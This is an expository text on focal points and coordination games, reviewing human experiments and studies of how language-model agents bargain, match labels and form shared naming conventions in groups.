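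A ten-cent difference in payoffs reduced the match rate among players choosing between X and Y from 64 to 38 per cent, well below chance. Most players chose the option that the other player preferred. Of those playing as Player 1, 78 per cent chose X, and of those playing as Player 2, 72 per cent chose Y. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the option they preferred themselves.

Unequal payoffs gave the two roles opposite incentives, so the average across roles roughly shows how much the label still influenced choices. With equal payoffs, 76 per cent chose X. With unequal payoffs, the averages were 53, 47 and 48 per cent, so the label had almost no effect. The Sears Tower kept a slight advantage when the payoffs differed by one dollar, with an average of about 60 per cent, but lost it when they differed by ten dollars.

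### Why the mistake changed direction

Crawford and colleagues explained the results with a level-k model. Their level-0 player chooses the match that pays him more with a probability p above one half, however small the difference in payoff. He uses the label only if both matches pay him the same.

A level-1 Player 1 therefore expects her partner to choose X with probability p. If h is the larger payoff, X is worth 5p to her on average and Y is worth h(1 − p). She gives way and chooses X if

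p > h / (5 + h).

This threshold is 50.5 per cent when h is $5.10, 54.5 per cent when it is $6, and 66.7 per cent when it is $10. If p is 52 per cent, for example, level-1 players give way when the payoffs differ by ten cents but not when they differ by a dollar, which is the reversal in the table.

Level-2 players do the opposite of level-1 players, because they expect their partner to be at level 1. Two players match only if one chooses their own favourite and the other chooses their partner's. If a share v of the players in each role choose their own favourite, the match rate is 2v(1 − v), which is at most one half. It is 37.5 per cent when v is a quarter, roughly the share in the ten-cent game.

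These players would have earned much more by using team reasoning. If both had followed the label in the ten-cent game, Player 1 would have earned $5 every time and Player 2 $5.10. With the choices people actually made, each earned about $1.90 on average. But how a team reasoner should choose is less clear when the payoffs are $5 and $10, because no rule is then best for both players. For this reason, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* treats team reasoning as limited to games with negligible payoff differences.

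The level-k model also has trouble explaining choices in other games. It implies that labels matter only when each player's own payoffs are exactly equal, which Isoni and colleagues consider too extreme. They cite two games from Faillo and colleagues' experiment, each with three options and no salient label. In both games, one option paid the players 10 and 9, and another paid them 9 and 10. When the third option paid 9 and 8, only 5.6 per cent of players chose it. When it paid 9 each, 69 per cent did, although the model predicts that nobody above level 0 would. Equal payoffs can evidently make an option a focal point even when it is neither player's favourite.

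Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes led more people to match on the salient label when the payoffs were equal, but had no effect on matching when the payoffs were unequal.

### When labels keep their force

Rojo Arjona and colleagues tried making the label more conspicuous. Players saw a pie with one red slice and one or more white ones, and earned money if they chose the same slice. One white slice reversed the two players' payoffs from the red slice, and any other white slices paid the same as the red one. Each of the 210 players, all students at the University of East Anglia, saw only one size of pie, with 2, 3, 7 or 11 slices, and the red slice was more conspicuous in the pies with more white ones.

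The table shows how many students chose the red slice, with the chance of a match in brackets.

| Payoffs for a match | 2 slices | 3 slices | 7 slices | 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 70% (58%) | 83% (71%) | 92% (84%) | 92% (85%) |
| 10.1 and 10 | 54% (50%) | 73% (57%) | 78% (63%) | 77% (61%) |
| 11 and 10 | 53% (50%) | 61% (47%) | 69% (54%) | 72% (58%) |
| 15 and 6 | 54% (49%) | 59% (42%) | 66% (50%) | 72% (57%) |

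With two slices, even a 1 per cent difference in payoffs reduced matching to chance, much as it had in the game with X and Y. With eleven slices, 72 per cent chose the red slice even when one player would earn 15 from it and the other 6. Conflict still reduced matching, but players could still use the label to match. Neither level-k theory nor team reasoning predicts this difference without further assumptions, because the red slice was already salient on the smallest pie.

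Another 98 students saw pies of all four sizes. On the two-slice pie, 85 per cent of them chose red when the payoffs were 10.1 and 10, compared with 54 per cent in the first experiment. They had no feedback until the end, so they could not have learned from successful matches. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that students saw the red slice as a solution on the larger pies and then applied the same rule to the smaller ones.

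On the two-slice pie, when white paid both players 11 and red paid both 10, 84 per cent of this second group chose white, so the students were not choosing red automatically.

Players sometimes choose a label that stands out over one that would pay them both more. Bodoff (2020), in *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, gave students pairs of words with different payoffs. A match on "blue" might pay each player 5 points and a match on "green" 10. When the words appeared alone, students chose the higher payoff and almost ignored the labels. But if the words came with a picture that both described, students mostly chose the word they thought fit the picture better. Payoffs seemed to matter only when the two words were about equally salient.

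Any match in these games paid both players equally, so their interests did not conflict, and the results do not contradict those of Crawford and colleagues. They do show that a higher payoff is not always the stronger cue. Players shown a picture can match by choosing the word that describes it, and the payoffs do not help them identify that word.

In an earlier, 2013 version of their disc game, Isoni and colleagues found that closeness helped players agree even when they wanted different discs, though conflict still reduced agreement. They thought players might rely more on closeness if the conflict was less obvious, so they decided to hide the payoffs.

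In one condition of the new experiment, each player knew only what the discs were worth to himself. Suppose one disc is worth £10 to a player and the other £11. If both players take the closer disc, they always agree and earn £10.50 each on average. If each takes the disc worth more to him, they agree only half the time and earn £5.50 on average. The private values did not help the players agree, but players could not ignore them, and they agreed no more often than when all the values were public. When neither player knew any of the values, closeness helped more, but still less than in games without conflict.

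### Dividing discs with a language model

Two copies of a language model always match if both choose the salient label, but if each chooses its own favourite, they never match, because their favourites differ even though they reason in the same way.

Aharon and colleagues tested models on the Bargaining Table, a game with conflicting interests that Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020) had used with students. The board is a nine-by-nine grid with a square for each player and several discs. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value.

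On the first board, Blue's square is in row 6, column 2, written (6, 2), and Yellow's is at (6, 9). The table shows the number of steps along rows and columns from each square to each disc.

| Disc | Value | Steps from Blue | Steps from Yellow | Nearer player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | 3 | 3 | 10 | Blue |
| (4, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 | Blue |
| (1, 7) | 3 | 10 | 7 | Yellow |
| (1, 8) | 1 | 11 | 6 | Yellow |
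| (9, 8) | 2 | 9 | 4 | Yellow |

If both players assign each disc to the nearer player, they earn 6 points each. If both claim every disc, they disagree about all 12 points' worth and lose 2.4 points each.

With k discs, each player has 2ᵏ possible assignments, so there are 4ᵏ pairs of assignments. (Aharon and colleagues print 2ᵏ⁺¹, which seems to be a misprint.) In 2ᵏ of these pairs, the players agree about every disc. On the first board, that is 32 agreements out of 1,024 pairs. Each agreement is an equilibrium, even the one that gives one player everything, because a player who alone reassigned any disc would create a dispute and lose points.

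All 32 agreements give the players the same combined total of 12 points, so trying to maximise that total does not favour any of them. The players still need a rule for deciding who gets which disc.

The penalty is small enough to make claiming tempting. Suppose the partner will concede a disc worth v with probability q. Claiming the disc earns qv − 0.2v(1 − q) on average. Conceding it earns −0.2vq, since the players also disagree if each assigns the disc to the other, so claiming is better when q is above one in seven. A level-1 player who expects random choices will claim every disc, and two such players will lose 2.4 points each. A player should concede a disc only if she is at least 86 per cent sure that her partner will claim it, so nearness has to be a very reliable cue.

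### A larger model leaves more for the partner

Aharon and colleagues described the boards in words to GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. They then combined the models' assignments with those of 93 university students, who had not been playing against a language model in the original experiment.

The researchers compared a plain prompt with four others:

- The cooperative prompt told the model to maximise the two players' total payoff.
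- The greedy prompt told it to maximise its own.
- The saliency prompt told it to anticipate the other player and prefer discs that he was unlikely to take for himself. This was quite different from the saliency prompt for the lists, which recommended the odd one out.
- The all-features prompt described the same four principles as the one for the lists.

The table gives the model's average payoffs when it played as Blue. They are much larger than the 12 points available on the first board, so they are mainly useful for comparison with one another.

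| Prompt | 20B: human | 20B: model | 120B: human | 120B: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.81 | 28.47 | 32.03 | 28.53 |
| Cooperative | 18.10 | 29.93 | 32.89 | 29.10 |
| Greedy | 15.00 | 25.25 | 31.51 | 27.32 |
| Saliency | 26.44 | 24.27 | 33.26 | 28.38 |
| All-features | 9.62 | 26.90 | 30.18 | 28.74 |

Aharon and colleagues conclude that the larger model does substantially better. Its combined payoff with the human was higher than the smaller model's under every prompt. But with the plain prompt, the human's average payoff rose by 13.22 points and the model's by only 0.06. With the cooperative prompt, the larger model earned slightly less than the smaller one.

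The smaller model probably claimed discs that people also claimed. A person who would otherwise have received such a disc loses its full value and incurs the penalty, while the model incurs only the penalty, which it can offset with discs that people concede. The disputes may also have arisen because the smaller model miscalculated distances from coordinates. Both models come from a single family, so the comparison is limited evidence about the effect of size in general.

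The greedy prompt lowered the payoff of both models. It did not make them claim everything, since their human partners scored above zero, which is impossible against a player who claims everything. Asking the smaller model to cooperate gave it the highest average payoff of any model in the table but hardly changed the combined payoff. The saliency prompt raised the human partner's payoff the most with both models.

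The all-features prompt was especially bad for people playing with the smaller model. The four principles can pick out a disc, but deciding who should have it takes a cue that relates discs to players, such as nearness. A disc in the middle of the board may be the obvious choice in a matching game, but here it is the hardest to assign by nearness.

More reasoning made little difference to the combined payoff. With the plain prompt, the average for the two models was 53.08 on low effort, 55.07 on medium and 53.59 on high. With the other prompts, the payoff differed by at most 4.4 points between effort settings, but was at least 10.9 points higher for the larger model than for the smaller one. These averages could hide a gain for one model and a loss for the other.

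### Nearness or fairness

Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B played most like an agent that always assigns a disc to the nearer player. The model may have found the focal rule, but it might also have been dividing the points fairly. On the first board, assigning discs by nearness gives each player exactly half.

Players on that board could not reliably agree by considering fairness alone. Blue can receive 6 points from any two of the three discs worth 3, or from one of them together with the discs worth 1 and 2. That makes six equal divisions, only one of which assigns the discs by nearness. Two players who each chose an equal division at random would agree on all five discs one time in six. A model that reliably chose the division based on nearness must therefore be using distance, but perhaps only to choose among divisions it already considered fair.

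A board where dividing the discs by nearness is unfair would distinguish these explanations. Suppose the disc at (1, 7) were moved to (1, 3), which is 6 steps from Blue and 11 from Yellow. Giving each disc to the nearer player would then give Blue 9 points and Yellow 3. The model should play as Yellow, because as Blue it could take all three valuable discs either out of self-interest or because they are nearer. As Yellow, a model that followed nearness would accept 3 points, one that wanted an equal division would claim 6, and one that cared only about its own payoff might claim all 12.

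It would also help to remove nearness as a cue, as Isoni and colleagues did by placing discs at equal distances from both players. The first board has no such positions because the two squares are seven columns apart. If Yellow's square moved to (6, 8), every disc in column 5 would be equally far from both players. An equal division would still be possible, but a model that had relied on nearness could no longer use it to choose one.

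Some evidence suggests that other models seldom ask for much more than half. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April 2026, compared 25 models from seven developers. When different models bargained with one another, their demands clustered between 32 and 51 per cent of what was available. This held even for models that rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so modest demands need not reflect a general wish to cooperate. A player may ask for about half because an equal split is fair, or because it expects its partner to see half as the obvious choice. Either reason could also explain Faillo and colleagues' result with the equal third option.

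### The comparison across developers

The coordination games in the same comparison included a focal-point game and a battle of the sexes. Across the category, the models' coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent, with no consistent difference between developers. Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These coordination rates are hard to compare with those from Crawford and colleagues' experiment or the Bargaining Table, because the models played each game for 5 to 20 rounds and their prompts included the full history of earlier rounds. In a battle of the sexes, players who can see earlier rounds can take turns at their preferred match, which is impossible in a single round. In a focal-point game, they can return to an option that worked. The options also had randomly assigned, abstract labels, such as "Option J"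 and "Option F", which removes most of what might make one stand out at the start. A high rate may therefore reflect how well the models used the history, rather than whether they could find a focal point without it.

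## Repeated matching in groups of models

Players who remember earlier rounds can match by repeating whatever worked. Lewis counted precedent as a kind of salience, one that can favour any option. Two players who happened to match on 37 have a reason to name 37 again, even if 7 or 42 would have come to mind first. The first round of a repeated game therefore shows what stood out at the start, and later rounds increasingly reflect precedent.

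Precedent is less straightforward in a group whose members keep changing partners, because each player has a different history and a choice that worked with one partner may fail with the next. Researchers use the naming game to study how such groups come to agree.

### How the naming game works

The game is older than language models. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, which Andrea Baronchelli and four colleagues published in 2006, analysed it mathematically, and people have since played it in laboratories. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of language-model agents play it. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, but each had its own record of past play. An interaction has five steps:

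1. The experimenters' program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of permitted names, and a record of its last five interactions. The names are single letters, in a new random order for each agent every time.
3. Each agent chooses a name without access to the other's choice.
4. Both gain 100 points if the names match, and both lose 50 if they don't.
5. Each agent's record gains both choices and the result, and drops its oldest entry if it is full.

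The prompt contains no information about a group or how the program selects partners. Agents have a reason to match their current partner, but no reason to bring about agreement across the group.

### Three rounds with two letters

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B chose after different histories. With an empty record, it chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference. The table shows its next choice after one interaction. (The paper prints one of these figures as 0.0951, but the other numbers in the same table require 0.951.)

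| What happened | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| Both played M | 99.0% |
| Both played Q | 0.3% |
| The agent played Q, its partner M | 95.1% |
| The agent played M, its partner Q | 0.5% |

An agent nearly always repeated a name that had matched, and nearly always adopted its partner's name after a miss.

Suppose there are four agents. In the first round, A plays Q and B plays M, so they fail to match. C and D both play M and match. In the second round, A meets C. A has switched to M and C has stayed with M, so they match 94 per cent of the time. B meets D. B has switched to Q and D has stayed with M, so they almost certainly fail to match.

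By the third round, the choice of M has started to spread through the group from a single early match. A and C have both just matched on M and will choose it at least 99.9 per cent of the time. B has missed twice, most recently when its partner chose M, and now chooses M 85 per cent of the time. If B meets A, they will probably match. D matched on M but then missed when its partner chose Q, and now chooses Q 84 per cent of the time. If D chooses Q against C, it will miss again, and its latest evidence will favour M.

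Agents can do all this without reasoning about their partners, by repeating what worked and copying the partner after a failure. Copying works poorly for two agents who keep meeting each other, because both switch after a miss. With the figures in the table, A and B would match only 5 per cent of the time if they met again in the second round. Copying works in a group because the last partner's choice is a clue to the next one's. The agents had no information about how the program chose their partners, so their success does not show that they understood this.

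### A group preference without an individual one

The main experiments used groups of 24 agents and ten letters. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama, all of them now old. Agents choosing at random from ten letters would match one time in ten. Rounds are counted so that agents play equally often in groups of any size. By round 15, groups of every model except Llama 2 had each settled on one letter. Groups of 200 agreed at a similar speed, and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement. Each agent saw the letters in its own random order, so the groups could not have agreed by taking the first letter listed.

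When the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A. Single agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had any record of earlier rounds, so precedent only reinforced an existing preference. With the ten-letter list, which did not include A, individual agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choices, but their groups still settled on some letters much more often than others.

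The experiment with Q and M shows how this can happen. In the first two interactions, agents chose the letters about equally often. They began to favour M in the third, when some agents had conflicting evidence. After two misses, an agent adopted its partner's latest letter 85 per cent of the time if that letter was M, but only 45 per cent if it was Q. Agents that had matched once and then missed also abandoned Q more readily than M. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M rose to 56 per cent. Agents then saw and matched on M more often, which strengthened its lead.

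M therefore had an advantage that did not show in the first choices. This looks a little like higher-order salience, since the letter stood out only after play had begun. The agents may, however, have given M more weight when they read a mixed record, without considering how their partners would view it.

Treating the letters unequally can even help agents match, because the difference between the labels breaks a tie, as Schelling thought labels should. Two agents who had failed to match, swapped letters and failed again would match 53 per cent of the time in the third round. If they had been as ready to adopt Q as M, they would have matched only 26 per cent of the time, because they would usually have swapped again.

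### When a label overcomes precedent

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups hold to an established name. They filled every agent's record with successful matches on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The share of these agents needed to switch the whole group to the other letter ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, which is a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2.

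The result depended heavily on which letter the group started with. Groups gave up a letter more easily if they were less likely to have chosen it themselves. Llama 3.1 groups that started with their weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents, even though every agent had a record of unbroken success. For these models, precedent is a strong cue, but it does not always remove the influence of the labels.

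### What changes with the size of the group

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies much larger groups by replacing the running models with tables of probabilities. When there are two names and an agent's record holds up to five interactions, the record can take 1,365 forms, including the empty one. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either name after each possible record. A simulated agent looks up its current record in the table and draws a name with the listed probability. In tests, the simulated groups gave results close to those of groups of real models.

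The experiments used eleven pairs of words with social meanings and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (from the Qwen family). In groups of 24, the agents' first choices related to the group's eventual choice in three ways, and GPT-4o and Llama each showed all three with the word pairs below.

| Effect of interaction | Words | Single agent's first choice | Name the group favoured |
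|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies a preference | American, Mexican | Leans towards Mexican | Mexican, more strongly |
| Creates a preference | White, African | Neutral | African |
| Reverses a preference | straight, gay | Leans towards straight | gay |

"Neutral" was a strict standard, equivalent to a first choice within about one percentage point of an even split. The older mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only amplification. The other two effects occur only when agents' preferences depend on their record, as they did with Q and M.

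Groups of different models also settled on different words. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had almost the same initial tendencies. Testing one copy of a model is therefore an unreliable way to predict what a group of copies will agree on. An observer also cannot infer from a group's convention which word first stood out to its members.

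The agents made even their first choices after reading that a match would earn points, so these choices correspond to "coordinate" rather than "pick". They are not a pure measure of primary salience, because an agent with an empty record might already be choosing what it predicts a partner will choose.

The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. When GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", larger groups were more likely to settle on "African".

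| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100%, to three figures |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White"). Size could also change which word won. Llama agents' preference switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more.

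Flint and colleagues explain this by luck mattering less in larger groups. In a small group, a few chance matches can put either name into most of the agents' records, and the group then quickly settles on that name. In a large group, chance differences mostly cancel out. If every agent tosses a coin for its first choice, the share choosing one name typically differs from half by about 16 percentage points in a group of ten, but by only 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. The small, steady pull towards the stronger name therefore has time to determine the outcome in a large group.

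For an unlimited number of agents, the researchers describe the process with an equation that has no chance in it. If xₖ is the share of agents with record k, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term represents agents that leave record k when they play again, and the sum represents agents that arrive at it. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i will have record k after meeting one with record j. Once every agent's record contains only the same name, the shares stop changing, so agreement on either name is a possible steady state.

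For some word pairs, agreement on the weaker name is unstable, so a few stray choices can start a move away from it. For others, agreement on either name is stable, but a large group that starts with empty records always moves towards the stronger one. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" were an exception because neither agreement was stable, so they remained divided.

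### Agreement that nothing rewards

In August 2026, *Science Advances* published an experiment in which groups of up to about 1,000 agents reached agreement without any reward for it. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes the set-up. Half the agents start with an arbitrary opinion labelled "k", and half with another labelled "z". The program repeatedly selects an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current opinions, and prompts it to say which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory, and the prompt contains no request to agree with anyone.

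Most models tended to join the majority. If m is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group, the probability that an agent chose that opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β, the "majority force", depends on the model and the size of the group. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 3 supports the majority 77 per cent of the time, which makes the majority grow. With a β of 0.5, it does so only 55 per cent of the time, and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is a β of 1. Full agreement within a reasonable time takes a stronger force, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

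In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The majority force usually weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. The figures for the biggest groups are based mainly on the measured force. The earlier version of the study includes only one full simulation with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo.

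Size had the opposite effect in the naming game, where large groups nearly always agreed, and more predictably. This is probably because an agent in the naming game reads at most five past interactions, however large the group, while an agent in the other experiment reads a list that grows with the group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the size limit reflects how well a model can detect a narrow majority in a long list, since models still followed a 75 to 25 majority perfectly at every size. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major decline in performance on simple counting tasks as lists got longer. Both findings could be right if a model can count opinions when asked to, but does not count them carefully when a prompt only asks which opinion it supports.

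Labels could override the majority here too. When the opinions were "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that they did not reliably join even a unanimous group. The researchers used meaningless letters and swapped them at random to keep such preferences out of their results.

This experiment serves roughly as a baseline for the naming game, as "pick" does for "coordinate". It shows that many models copy a visible majority by default. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, rightly cautions that the results do not show that the agents understood one another or intended to cooperate. Copying may also explain some of the agreement in the naming game, since models can adopt a partner's last choice. Running the naming game without points would show how much of that agreement depends on the reward.

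### Shared names outside set games

Agents that work or talk together for long periods also develop shared expressions. In a blog post, Baronchelli (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) searched 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts for names that agents had coined. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few caught on. Agents that were more exposed to a name were more likely to adopt it, and adoption was highest close to the agent that had coined it. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better.

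These patterns do not show whether a name spread because it stood out. A short name may be more noticeable, but it is also quicker to write. Agents near the coiner see the name more often, but they may also be more likely to need a name for the same tool or plan. The record also does not show which name each agent would have used if it had never seen the popular one, so there is no equivalent of the first round in a naming game.

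Copying alone can give a group many shared patterns of behavior. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied thousands of agents that used a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. The wiki's history recorded what each agent could see before it wrote. Simple models in which agents copied what was visible reproduced most of the patterns in how the real agents formed names and gathered on pages.

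Price and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of history in follow-up experiments with objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents still introduced labels for the objects, and separate populations settled on different labels. If those populations ran on the same model, a shared default cannot fully explain their choices, because it would have led them all to the same label. But agents who chose labels by chance and then copied one another would also settle on different labels in different populations, even if none of the winning labels stood out.
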